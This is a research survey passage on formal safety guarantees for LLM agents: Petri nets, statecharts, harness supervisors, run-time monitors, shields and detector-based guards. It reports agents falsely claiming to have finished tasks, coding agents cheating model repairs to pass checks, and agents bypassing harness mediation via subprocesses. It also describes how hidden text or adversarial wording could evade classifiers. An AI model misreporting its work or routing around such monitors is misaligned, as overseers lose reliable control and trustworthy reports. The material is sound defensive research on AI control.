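Xavier and colleagues tried Agentproof on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects and ten had no human step. The researchers had written the workflows themselves and included typical defects on purpose, so the results show that the checks work but don't measure how common such defects are. The structural checks were also fast, taking about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps.

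In LangGraph programs, the tool recognises a human step by looking for the word "human" in the step's name. This is a weak point, because it misses a real approval step named *sign_off* and wrongly counts an automatic step named *humanise_text*.

Agentproof's model is a typed graph, which can miss a repeated action that a Petri net would block. Suppose an agent gets an approval, deploys, runs a test and then returns to the deployment step. Every path from the start to that step passes through the human approval step, so the stricter check succeeds, although one approval covers any number of deployments. In a Petri net where deploying uses up the approval token, the second deployment cannot happen without a second approval.

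In the other example, a human review and a security scan run in parallel, and deployment waits for both. The graph contains a path from the start through the scan to deployment that skips the human review, so Agentproof would raise a false alarm. A Petri net represents the wait correctly because the deployment transition needs a token from each branch.

Agentproof can also check the order of events. The developer writes a policy in one of seven forms, and the tool turns it into a finite automaton. The tool then searches every combination of a graph step and an automaton state. With 12 steps and a two-state automaton, there are at most 24 combinations.

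One of the sample policies, "Deploy approval", is written as `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. Its automaton starts in an idle state. A deployment moves it to a waiting state, and an approval moves it back. The policy is violated only if a second deployment occurs while the automaton is waiting. An agent therefore satisfies the policy if it deploys first and gets approval afterwards, or if it deploys once and never gets approval. Usually, approval is required before each deployment, but the policy language has no operators that refer to the past. Xavier and colleagues list this among the language's limitations. They also report that the language can express all 15 sample policies, but they wrote both the policies and the language.

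### Running an agent on a net or a statechart

Some developers use these formalisms to run agents rather than to check them. *Beyond Prompt Chaining* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2025) describes TB-CSPN, a system that coordinates agents with a coloured Petri net. A language model reads a news item and produces a token that carries weighted topics, such as 0.9 for the AI sector. If a weight exceeds a threshold, such as 0.85, a rule issues an instruction and a worker program carries it out. The system calls the language model only once per item.

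On 30 items of financial news, TB-CSPN processed 199.5 items per minute. A LangGraph version processed 74.8 and made three times as many calls to the model. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the Petri net. The researchers had the LangGraph version call the model at each of its three steps because, they said, LangGraph's architecture requires it. Steps and routers in LangGraph are ordinary functions, as the code samples in the study by Chen and colleagues show, so a programmer could write the same threshold rule there and make one call per item. The experiment shows that replacing model calls with rules saves time and money, which would be true in either framework.

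Borghoff and colleagues also argue that the net makes it possible to verify mathematically how the agents coordinate, but their evaluation measures speed, memory use and success rates. Even with such a proof, the model would still set the weights. If hidden text in a news item caused the model to raise a weight from 0.3 to 0.9, the transition would fire without breaking any rule of the net.

The software company HASH also uses Petri nets to coordinate agents. In *Petri Net-Powered Agents*, Ma (2026) explains that the company chose them mainly because tokens can represent anything that agents compete for, such as a budget for model calls or exclusive access to a file. Before the work begins, the company can check that human approval always precedes deployment and simulate how long the work will take. If an agent fails or a reviewer rejects a result, it can repeat the analysis from the new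 marking. Ma gives no measurements, and cautions that a guarantee of reaching an end state may mean only that the agents will give some answer, not that they will achieve the goal.

Stately Agent, a JavaScript library, applies statecharts to language-model agents. According to Stately's undated product page, *Build reliable AI agents with state machines*, the developer draws or writes a chart, and the model chooses among the events available in the current state. In the page's example, an agent that tells jokes decides what to do next based on the rating of its last joke.

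The model can therefore see which actions are permitted, unlike the agent in Gu and Zhu's calculation of refused calls.

Stately promises more predictable agents and steps that developers can test separately, but it does not offer a proof of safety, and running a chart does not provide one. To be sure that no tool call starts during a freeze, a developer still has to translate the chart for a model checker, using the library's own rule for handling two events that arrive together.

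### Message charts without deadlocks

Agents that send each other messages can deadlock, with each waiting for another. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language whose workflows cannot deadlock. It uses message sequence charts, diagrams with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. The programmer describes the whole conversation in one text and names the one participant who decides each choice or loop. The software, ZipperGen, then derives a separate program for each participant.

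In the first example, a planner writes a plan and decides whether a human reviewer should see it. If so, the reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator. In either case, the planner sends the plan to an executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then writes a summary using the result and the critique, if there is one.

The executor might finish before the reviewer has opened the plan. If the orchestrator took messages in the order they arrived, it would then process the result first, as if there were no review, and the run could no longer end as the workflow prescribes. ZipperGen avoids this by adding control messages. When the planner makes its decision, it tells the reviewer and the orchestrator which branch it chose, so the orchestrator knows whether to wait for a critique before it reads the result.

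Some workflows need these extra messages. If one agent tosses a coin until it gets tails and another must perform one action per toss, the second can't determine when to stop unless the first sends it a message.

Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs produce exactly the same runs as the original description, apart from the control messages, and that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. They checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean. The argument follows the structure of the description, so it doesn't require searching states. The size of the derived programs grows only in proportion to the length of the description times the number of participants.

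The guarantee also covers workflows that a language model writes while the system is running. The model can't reasonably be expected to write several programs whose messages always match, so with ZipperGen it writes one description. The software then only has to check the description's syntax and types.

Like soundness, the guarantee means that a run can always finish, not that it will. A loop that ends when a model approves the result may still run forever. Freedom from deadlock also doesn't make a workflow safe. In the example with the reviewer, the executor may carry out the plan while the human is still reading it, because the planner sends the plan to both without waiting for an answer. Bollig and colleagues chose this order deliberately so that the review affects the summary without delaying the work. If the plan could delete a database, the programmer would have to write the workflow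 so that the executor receives the plan only after the human approves it. ZipperGen would preserve this order, but it would not warn the programmer if the order were missing.

### Would a simpler monitor do?

Most researchers who want guarantees for language-model agents have chosen tools other than Petri nets and statecharts. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and sorted them by method. Thirteen use temporal logic, four use graphs or automata, four use theorem proving and one uses a probabilistic model. Nine rely at least partly on heuristics, such as asking a language model to judge a plan, which give no formal guarantee. The classification has no category for either Petri nets or statecharts.

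Of the thirteen studies that use temporal logic, five only translate requirements into formulas and do not verify an agent. The review is also incomplete. When the team repeated its search in September 2026, it found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

There are good reasons to prefer simpler methods. Xavier and colleagues concede that a short script can find a dead end in a graph, and say that the value of Agentproof lies in extracting the graph from four different frameworks. The workflows they tested had 5 to 12 steps, and loops of this size rarely need methods that can handle billions of states. A run-time monitor doesn't need a model of the whole loop either, because it only has to detect the events that its rule mentions.

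Some requirements concern the content of events rather than their order. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that responds to computer incidents by collecting diagnostics, saving a checkpoint, repairing the system and sending a report to an outside recipient. A temporal-logic monitor can require an approval and a recent checkpoint before the repair, but a few lines of ordinary code can more easily check whether the report contains confidential data or goes to the wrong address. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, runs both kinds of monitor on the same events and combines their verdicts. A coloured Petri net could in principle carry the report's text in a token, but it would still need ordinary code inside a guard to check that text.

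Simple monitors can also cause software to block approved actions. Suppose a monitor checks the rule "the agent never requests an unapproved repair". The first such request breaks the rule permanently, even if the software blocks the repair. If the software blocks repairs whenever the monitor reports a violation, it will then refuse every later repair, including approved ones. Ferrando's remedy is to judge each request by the actions that were completed and to record blocked attempts separately. A Petri net does this by default, because a transition that the harness refuses does not fire and so leaves the marking unchanged.

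A monitor can also treat an old checkpoint as recent if it measures age by counting events. Suppose "recent" means within the last six events. If someone stops sending diagnostic events to the monitor to save time, six events cover a longer period, and a checkpoint that would have been too old before the change can count as recent.

A program can enforce the rule "no more executions than approvals" with one integer variable. It adds one for each approval, subtracts one for each execution, and refuses to execute at zero. A finite automaton can enforce the rule only if the number of approvals is limited. The variable enforces the rule as well as a place in a Petri net does, but the net is better for analysis. Calculating one sum for each new transition shows whether the rule still holds, whereas in ordinary code someone has to find every line that changes the variable.

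The stronger argument for using a model is that the harness cannot refuse some events. A monitor that blocks the last step before a violation is enough if the harness controls that step. The release agent's harness did not control the last step, because a rollout that had already started could go live during a freeze. A monitor written for the rule "nothing goes live during a freeze" would detect the problem too late to prevent it. Someone who understood the infrastructure could write a stricter rule by hand, but they would be doing informally what the synthesis procedure computes.

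A simple monitor keeps the loop safe if every event that leads directly into a forbidden state is controllable. The monitor can still leave the agent with an approval it can never use, and detecting this requires a model of how the loop continues.

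## When does a proof about the model hold for the running system?

The Petri net represents the release agent's state as a marking of six numbers, one for each place, while the running system has files, credentials, servers and people. A proof about the net holds for that system only if the marking still describes reality after every real event. If the harness records an approval that nobody gave, the release can be unauthorised even though the proof is correct.

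### A small model that follows a large system

Gu and Zhu describe the running system by a set $X$ of concrete states, each including all the data, files, credentials and messages at one moment. Nobody could list this set, and parts of it are unknown. The net has a finite set $Q$ of reachable markings. A relation $\mathcal{R} \subseteq X \times Q$ pairs each concrete state with the marking that describes it.

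Many concrete states share a marking. The marking with one token in `approved` and three in `budget` describes every situation in which the human has approved a proposal and no call has run yet, whatever the patch contains and however the agent worded its request.

The net simulates the system if every real step has a counterpart in the net. Suppose $(x, M) \in \mathcal{R}$ and the system moves from $x$ to $x'$. Then one of two things must be true:

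- the marking still fits, so $(x', M) \in \mathcal{R}$, as when the agent drafts some text or reads a refusal;
- an enabled transition leads from $M$ to a marking $M'$ that fits, so $(x', M') \in \mathcal{R}$, as when the agent deploys and *execute* fires.

Under the usual definition, any matching transition is enough. Gu and Zhu require the transition that the harness actually records, because the harness decides on the next proposal using its own marking.

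The net must allow everything the system can do, and it may allow more, as with the crude model of the other aircraft in TCAS II. If the net simulates the system in this way, a proof that the net is safe also holds for the system. A proof that the net can finish may not hold, because the net's path to an end state may depend on a reply from a server that is permanently down.

### The transfer theorem

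Gu and Zhu prove that, under four assumptions, a supervisor that is safe on the net also keeps the running system safe. "Safe" means that no unauthorised action has been executed. The table has five rows because the last assumption, complete mediation, has two parts. The example in each row is a system that meets every requirement except that one and can reach an unsafe state.

| Assumption | What must be true | Example of a failure |
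|---|---|---|
| Initial match | The initial marking describes the real initial state | The net starts with an approval that no human gave |
| Step match | After each real step, the recorded marking still describes the real state | The harness records a call that deletes the production database as a call on the staging copy |
| Safety match | Every real state that fits an allowed marking is safe | The designers did not forbid the markings in which a credential has leaked |
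| Mediation of actions | Every consequential action of the agent passes through the harness | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell |
| Mediation of events | The harness records every outside event as an enabled uncontrollable transition | An incident freezes releases, the harness never learns of it, and it admits a release |

Let $x_k$ be the concrete state after $k$ steps and $M_k$ the marking that the harness then holds. The proof shows by induction on $k$ that $(x_k, M_k) \in \mathcal{R}$ and that the net can reach $M_k$ under the supervisor.

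At the start, the initial match guarantees that the marking fits the real state. Complete mediation leaves three possibilities for each later step. If the step is an action that the harness admitted, its transition was enabled and the supervisor permitted it, so the supervised net can reach the new marking. If it is an outside event, its transition was enabled and uncontrollable, and no supervisor blocks uncontrollable transitions, so the supervised net can reach the new marking in this case too. If it is an internal step, the marking doesn't change. In all three cases, the step match guarantees that the marking still fits the real state.

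A safe supervisor never lets the net reach a forbidden marking, so $M_k$ is always allowed. By the safety match, $x_k$ is then safe.

The theorem therefore covers a hijacked agent, but not harmful content inside a permitted call, such as a backdoor in an approved patch.

### What engineering can enforce

The initial match and the safety match depend on whoever writes the net. That person has to include every fact that safety depends on, and a sandbox cannot supply a missing one.

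Mediation of actions is the easiest to enforce by technical means. A sandbox blocks the agent's other routes to the outside world, and a trusted broker holds the credentials that the tools need, so a call that bypasses the harness can't authenticate. Mediation still needs testing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating.

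In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in their own harness, SpecHarness. They call an action closed if every available path with the same effect either goes through authorisation or is denied. In 1,628 stress tests they found 11 bypasses, four of them through subprocesses, and they stopped claiming full mediation for the affected paths. SpecHarness could block violations in advance for only 110 of its 250 mandatory requirements. For the other 140 it checks the result afterwards, which is acceptable only if the effects stay in an isolated workspace until the check.

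The step match depends on the software that translates a proposal into a transition, and Gu and Zhu consider this the part most prone to error. They also derive three rules about timing:

- The harness must handle proposals and events one at a time. Otherwise two agents could each see the last unit of budget, and both would spend it.
- An admitted action must take effect together with its transition, with no outside event in between.
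- The harness must record an event only after it has happened. If it added the approval token when it sent the request to the reviewer, the agent could execute before she answered.

Outside events are harder to track because a sandbox can't force anyone to report them. The harness does receive the result of a tool call, because it made the call, and it can be set to accept human approvals only through its own authenticated interface. But other systems have to report incidents, and the completion of rollouts that have already started, over an authenticated channel. Authentication proves who sent a report, but the report may still be false or late.

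If a report matches no enabled transition, the harness stops admitting actions and calls a human, because its marking may be wrong. This safeguard misses the most important cases, such as an event that nobody reports or an incident reported five minutes late. The late report still matches an enabled transition, because the incident transition is always enabled. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness query the source of a freeze for its current status before admitting a release. A freeze could still begin between the response and the release, so the deployment service would have to delay new freezes during that interval.

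### Models written by hand

A person or a program has to produce the net or chart. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SysMoBench* that an expert needs months to years to write a formal model of a real system's code. The code keeps changing in the meantime, so the step match can fail after an update that nobody copied into the model.

However, an expert can include things in the model that do not appear in any program. The release agent could not safely deploy because a rollout, once started, went live by itself. That behavior comes from the deployment infrastructure and need not appear in the agent's code.

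### Models extracted from code

Extraction is much faster. APSIS, which looks for bugs in workflow graphs, takes a median of 0.7 seconds per workflow, most of it spent building the model. Extraction works better when the programmer has specified more. According to Chen and colleagues, APSIS found the largest share of bugs, 92%, in workflows from Langflow, whose exported files state what type of data each step accepts and when a step is ready to run.

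*CaMeLoT* (2026) turns the code of an agent's plan into a finite state machine before the plan runs. Each tool call becomes a state, and the transition into it records the call and where the data came from. An *if* statement becomes a branching point, a state for each outcome, and a point where the two paths meet. *CaMeLoT* simplifies loops in a way that keeps every potential violation but may cause the checker to reject a safe plan.

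The extracted model covers only the code. A person still has to model human decisions, incidents and the behaviour of remote services.

### Models written by a language model

Language models can write the whole formal model from a description or source code, and several groups have measured how often they get it right. None gave the same tasks to human experts, so the figures don't show whether language models or experts are more reliable.

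In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (October 2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate plans into the input language of the model checker NuSMV, which then decided whether each plan reached its goal. Newer language models would probably do better.

| Model | Unusable translations | Correct verdicts among the rest | Correct verdicts without a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
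| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 52.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

In the last column, the language model judged the plan directly. Both models did better that way, so on this task the translation introduced more errors than the checker removed. With GPT-5, about 0.6% of the plans the checker accepted were invalid. Ramani and colleagues also found several translations that passed the check without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do.

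A wrong translation that the checker can read is worse than an unusable one, which is harmless because the checker rejects it. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) points out that nothing in a language model's proposal indicates that it is wrong.

In *TLA+-Bench*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested language models from 2025 on translating 100 system descriptions into TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables and the actions that change them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time, but only 16% of its specifications passed the full check. Many failed only because of wrong names, and with the right names supplied, the pass rate rose to 26%.

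Some of the passes were worthless. Of the 30 passing specifications from the three strongest models, nine could never leave their initial state, so they would satisfy almost any rule about what must not happen. Another nine checked only that the variables had values of the right type.

Language models are particularly weak at writing guards in statecharts. *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (2026) compared charts written by two older language models with correct ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The better model scored 0.75 for transitions, while the lowest score for guards was 0.23. In the two-region release agent, the guard on *execute* keeps a call from starting during a freeze.

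Writing a model of existing code is a different task because the model can be compared with the code. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* describes a rerun in which the latest leading LLMs wrote almost perfect syntax but averaged only about 46% on agreement with the code. Earlier, the team had asked Claude for a specification of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol, and Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper.

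The wrong models erred in two ways, and both appeared in one specification of the election procedure in ZooKeeper, a coordination service:

- The specification kept a server's old vote alongside its new one, whereas the real code overwrites the old vote. The model could therefore enter states that the system never reaches.
- The specification ignored any message from a later election round. The real code first updates its own round number and then processes the message, so the model lacked states that the system enters in every election.

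The missing states are the more serious error, because they break the step match.

Results improve greatly when the language model has to test its own work. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write TLA+ models, run the real system, and repair any TLA+ model that can't reproduce what the system did. According to SIGOPS, Specula gets full marks for agreement with the code on the SysMoBench tasks. A run takes about 1.5 to 10 hours. Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new. By publication, developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the team had reported.

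The agents sometimes cheated in these repairs. While modelling Kudu, another system based on Raft, an agent let every incoming message overwrite the end of a server's log. This made the model reproduce a recorded run, but it allowed a delayed message to delete an entry that the servers had already committed. Specula caught this by also checking the repaired model against the known rules of the protocol.

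Specula is designed to find bugs, and it reproduces each one in the real code before reporting it, which filters out false alarms. Reproduction doesn't help find bugs that the model can't express, so a clean result is much weaker evidence than a bug report.

### Replaying a log against the net

Conformance checking tests whether a model matches a system by replaying the system's real logs on the model. The replay starts from the initial marking and fires the transition corresponding to each log entry in order. If that transition isn't enabled, the log doesn't match the net at that point.

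Here is a log from the release agent, which has a budget of three calls. The deployment service recorded the calls, and the review system recorded the approvals.

| Entry | Event | idle | proposed | approved | running | budget | spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | propose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | approve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | execute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
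| 4 | finish | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | propose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | execute | not enabled | | | | | |
| 7 | finish | | | | | | |

*Execute* needs a token in approved, and there is none. To find the cause, we can add the missing token and continue replaying the log. After entry 7 there is one token in idle, as expected, but another is still in proposed. The *approve* transition moves a token from proposed to approved, so the log lacks an approval.

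The replay doesn't show why. The agent may have bypassed the harness, or the human may have approved the call and the review system failed to record it. The company may also allow routine releases without review, in which case the net is wrong.

A check of the final result would have found nothing wrong, because the release is live and may work correctly. *MANTRA* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks that inspect only the final state. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to agents that use tools, and gives an example of two runs with identical answers but different histories.

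A log of the transitions that the harness fired would always fit the net, because the harness fires only enabled ones. Finding a call that bypassed the harness requires replaying the tools' own records.

*M2-PALE* (2026) explains that a set of logs has perfect fitness if the net can replay every one of them from start to finish. Perfect fitness is weaker than simulation for two reasons. First, a net that allows every event at any time has perfect fitness but proves nothing. Second, the logs contain only what has happened so far. In one SysMoBench test, a certain kind of lock request could not be checked because it never occurred in the recorded run.

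### Evidence instead of the agent's word

Suppose the release agent reports that all tests have passed, and the harness puts a token into the place for passed tests. If the report is false, the marking no longer describes the real state, and the harness bases every later decision on that error. The harness should read the test results itself.

SpecHarness applies this rule to everything it records. The agent may propose an action, a repair or the end of the task, but it can't change the record. Permission to run a step doesn't count as evidence that the step worked. If the task is to produce an array of numbers, for instance, SpecHarness records it as done only after a separate program has checked that the file is in the right place, the array has the right shape and data type, and every value is finite. If that program crashes, the record doesn't change.

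Li and colleagues tested seven models on 87 tasks that involve tools and files. Without SpecHarness, the rate at which agents claimed to have finished a task was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than their success rate. The three most successful models claimed to have finished every task they failed. With SpecHarness, the average share of runs that failed but were accepted as complete fell from 32.8% to 12.8%, and the success rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1%.

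They compared several methods using the most successful model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Method | Tasks solved | Runs accepted although they had failed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides when it has finished | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| Rules that block individual actions | 78.2% | 24.1% |
| A check before the task can end | 79.3% | 20.7% |
| SpecHarness without its evidence-based record | 81.6% | 25.3% |
| SpecHarness | 85.1% | 6.9% |

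The fourth row suggests that the record accounts for most of the drop in false acceptances. The improvement in tasks solved is harder to attribute, because SpecHarness also gave the agent the list of failed checks and let it retry.

False acceptances remain partly because SpecHarness enforces only the requirements that a program can check reliably and treats the rest as advice. A language model must also first find the requirements in the instructions. In a small test of 14 tasks with 81 known requirements, the seven models found between 80% and 95%. A requirement the model misses is a gap in the safety match, like the credential leak the designers forgot to forbid.

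Evidence can also go out of date. Li and colleagues made 248 changes to files, settings and other things that earlier checks had relied on. SpecHarness still counted the old results in every case when it didn't track versions, but with version tracking it required the check to run again every time. For the release agent, this means that any edit to the patch must remove the token for passed tests, so the harness has to detect every edit.

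## What can be proved when the decision-maker is a learned model?

A safety proof for a supervised loop does not depend on how the agent chooses its proposals, so it covers a neural network as well as a hand-written program. It still holds if training changes the network halfway through a task. It is much harder to prove that the agent will get anything done, or that it will do no harm with the actions it is allowed to take.

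### Safety for any policy

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to choose its next proposal, given everything it has seen so far. A language model's policy depends on billions of learned numbers and every word in the prompt, so nobody can write it down in a form that people could reason about.

The proof doesn't need it. Suppose $S$ is a safe supervisor for a net $N$, and $\pi$ is any policy. The harness fires a transition for the agent only if the transition is enabled and $S$ permits it, whatever $\pi$ has proposed. Every run of the agent is therefore also a run of the supervised net:

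$$\mathrm{Runs}(\pi, S, N) \subseteq \mathrm{Runs}(S, N).$$

No run on the right reaches a forbidden marking, so no run on the left does either. Gu and Zhu state their guarantee this way, for every sequence of proposals and outside events. It holds even if the policy changes during the run. The same check applies whether the proposals come from a retrained model, a model that follows a hidden instruction, or an attacker who types them by hand.

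A nonblocking supervisor always leaves a path to an accepted end state, but a particular policy may never take it, so proving that the loop can finish does not prove that it will finish under that policy.

The argument requires a known set of actions with known effects. A tool that deploys one named release can meet this condition. Allowing a tool to run any shell command makes this difficult, because the tool's single transition would have to lead to every marking a command could produce, including forbidden ones. A safe supervisor would then have to block the tool. Designers can instead replace it with narrower tools or run the commands in a sandbox where they cannot affect safety.

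### Shields for agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy to earn more. It will try harmful actions while it learns, so it needs a safeguard from the start. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a shield, which restricts or corrects the agent's actions. They compute it in advance from a safety requirement and a rough model of the environment, much as one computes a supervisor, and they assume that the environment always responds in the worst way the model allows.

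In one example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and learns to save energy. It must learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because nobody knows this exactly. The designers do know that up to 1 litre per second flows out, and that between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear, and the tank must never overflow or run dry.

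The shield for this tank forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Otherwise the agent can take any action.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement also works for a finished policy that was never trained with a shield. During training, if an unsafe choice is credited with the reward for the safe action that replaced it, the agent may come to prefer the unsafe choice. Punishing the unsafe choice does not guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training.

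The guarantee also depends on the rough model. If the tank springs a leak and loses 3 litres per second, the guarantee no longer holds. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, once a shield observes something its model rules out, it permits every action from then on. A deployed system should instead stop, as Gu and Zhu's harness does when an event matches no enabled transition.

### When some risk is unavoidable

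A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to harm, however small the probability. In many environments this leaves the agent with almost no allowed actions, so researchers have turned to shields that keep the probability of harm below a limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a shield cannot always be both safe and as permissive as possible.

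The proof uses a small example. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe exit and a dangerous one that leads to disaster, and the designers accept a 50% chance of disaster. An agent that takes the dangerous exit only in the left room stays within that limit, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that interferes with neither agent must allow the dangerous exit in both rooms. A third agent can then take the dangerous exit in both rooms, which makes disaster certain. The shield observes only the room the agent is in, so it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other.

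Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional policy. There are usually several such shields, and the designers have to choose one.

Shields of this kind need the probabilities of the environment's responses, which someone usually has to estimate. If a robot slips in 5 of 100 trials, the estimate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be 10%. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a range for each probability and build a shield that is safe for the worst values in the ranges. More data narrows the ranges, so the shield can be less restrictive. In their experiments, shields built on single estimates sometimes broke the safety limit.

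This guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and only while the environment behaves as it did when the researchers collected the data. Other recent methods also depend on assumptions about the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield during training, but assumes an unchanging environment whose states and possible transitions are known. *ProSh* (2025) works without a model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a second learned component that estimates risk. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can generate the model automatically because its environments are simulated grid worlds, but no such simulation exists for a company's servers and staff.

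### A checker around a language model

*VerAct* (Nguyen, 2026) applies the same division of labour to language-model agents. The model proposes an action, and a symbolic checker tests it against constraints such as medication limits, financial thresholds and prerequisite operations. In 28,080 episodes with four language models, the agents succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. A baseline that used code-generation guardrails succeeded 15.4% of the time.

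Nguyen also had language models verify their own actions, which reduced performance by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the problems and arithmetic errors for 33.5%. A Petri net is suited to tracking events and quantities because its marking records what has already happened and how much is left.

The result of zero violations mainly confirms that the software works, because a correct checker blocks every violation of the constraints it enforces. As a statistical test, 28,080 episodes without a violation would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 9,400 for similar tasks. The any-policy argument gives a rate of exactly zero if the constraints and the checker are right. The 80.1% figure is more useful, because no proof predicts how often a restricted model will still complete its task.

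### Getting the task done

If the model never proposes a necessary step, a harness that can only refuse actions will wait forever. A fairness assumption would rule this out, but nothing about a language model justifies it.

The designers can at least guarantee that the loop ends. In the six-place release agent, only a proposal followed by a rejection can repeat forever. If the designers add a monitor place with 20 tokens and make each *propose* consume one, every run stops after at most 20 proposals. If the harness hands the task to a human when no tokens remain for another proposal or the model does not respond in time, the task either finishes or reaches someone who can deal with it.

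He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, try to make success more likely by giving the agent a verified plan. Before it calls any tool, the agent writes a plan as a graph of states and guarded transitions, similar to a flat statechart. It can include ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures. A program verifier then checks three things:

- every tool call satisfies the tool's stated conditions;
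- every path obeys the domain's policies;
- every state is reachable, and some transition is always possible until the plan ends.

One example is an airline agent that cancels reservations. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but only if the passenger has not flown any of the flights yet. A plan that checks the booking time but not whether any flights have been flown fails verification, and the agent has to repair it. If the agent runs out of attempts, it uses the best partly verified plan.

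While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would violate a policy. The agent then receives the reason and the remaining steps of its plan, so it can look for another route instead of guessing.

On 207 tasks with four language models, Soteria had no policy violations, while the best baseline complied in at most 93% of runs. Soteria's success rate was on average 1.7 times that of the best baseline, with gains of 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points depending on the model and benchmark. Language models drafted the formal policies, but He and colleagues corrected and completed them by hand, so the results do not show how well Soteria works with the uncorrected drafts.

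The verified plan shows that the task has a permitted route to an end, which may be a refusal if the customer isn't eligible, but it does not force the model to take that route. Soteria has a strict mode that permits only the transitions in the plan, but the model could still fail to act. If the plan leaves only one possible call, ordinary software could make it without asking the model.

### Guards that depend on a learned detector

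Some guards depend on facts that only a learned model can assess. For example, Gu and Zhu represent an email in the net only by its class, such as harmless or suspicious. They treat judgments as uncontrollable, so their supervisor handles either answer, but it does not account for wrong answers. If a classifier labels a malicious email harmless, the marking is wrong from then on.

Small error rates add up. If a detector misses 1% of hazards and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses at least one of 100 hazards is

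$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Misses are often not independent, because a detector that overlooks one well-disguised attack will probably overlook its copies too. The table shows how much this dependence matters.

| Miss rate | All misses coincide | Independent misses | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1% |

The worst-case probability that a run contains at least one miss is the sum of the individual probabilities, up to 100%. This occurs if no two misses fall in the same run. If all misses coincide, most runs have none, but a run with any misses has all 100.

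*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes an upper limit on the risk that holds however the individual risks are correlated. In its example, an agent wants to send a summary of two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives a 45% probability that one message contains confidential information and a 25% probability for the other. A monitor that checks each message separately against a 50% threshold lets both through. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and up to 70% if they are not. A monitor that applies the same threshold to this combined probability blocks the call.

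For a long run, the exact calculation would grow exponentially with the number of uncertain facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that can overestimate the risk but never underestimates it. The monitor may therefore block a safe call, but it never allows a call that the exact calculation would have blocked.

The result depends on the accuracy of the error rates used to calculate it. A detector that makes no mistakes in 300 tests could still, at 95% confidence, have an error rate of 1%. To keep the total risk over 100 hazards below 5% in the worst case, its error rate would have to be at most 0.05%. Showing this takes about 6,000 tests without a miss. The tests must also resemble the hazards the agent will face.

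Attackers are the bigger problem, because Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot change the error rates. This could be true if, for instance, the detector only reads inputs from trusted sources. But if an attacker finds a wording that the detector always misses, the miss rate for that attack is 100%, whatever rate the tests measured. Their bound can therefore cover accidents, but it covers attacks only if the assumption holds.

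Using a detector only to take permissions away is safer. If the loop is already safe with the detector switched off, the detector's mistakes can block useful work or fail to add protection, but they can't make the loop unsafe. A release agent can work this way if it needs human approval even when the malware scan finds nothing, but a self-driving car can't, because it has no other way to detect a pedestrian ahead.

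### Harm inside a permitted action

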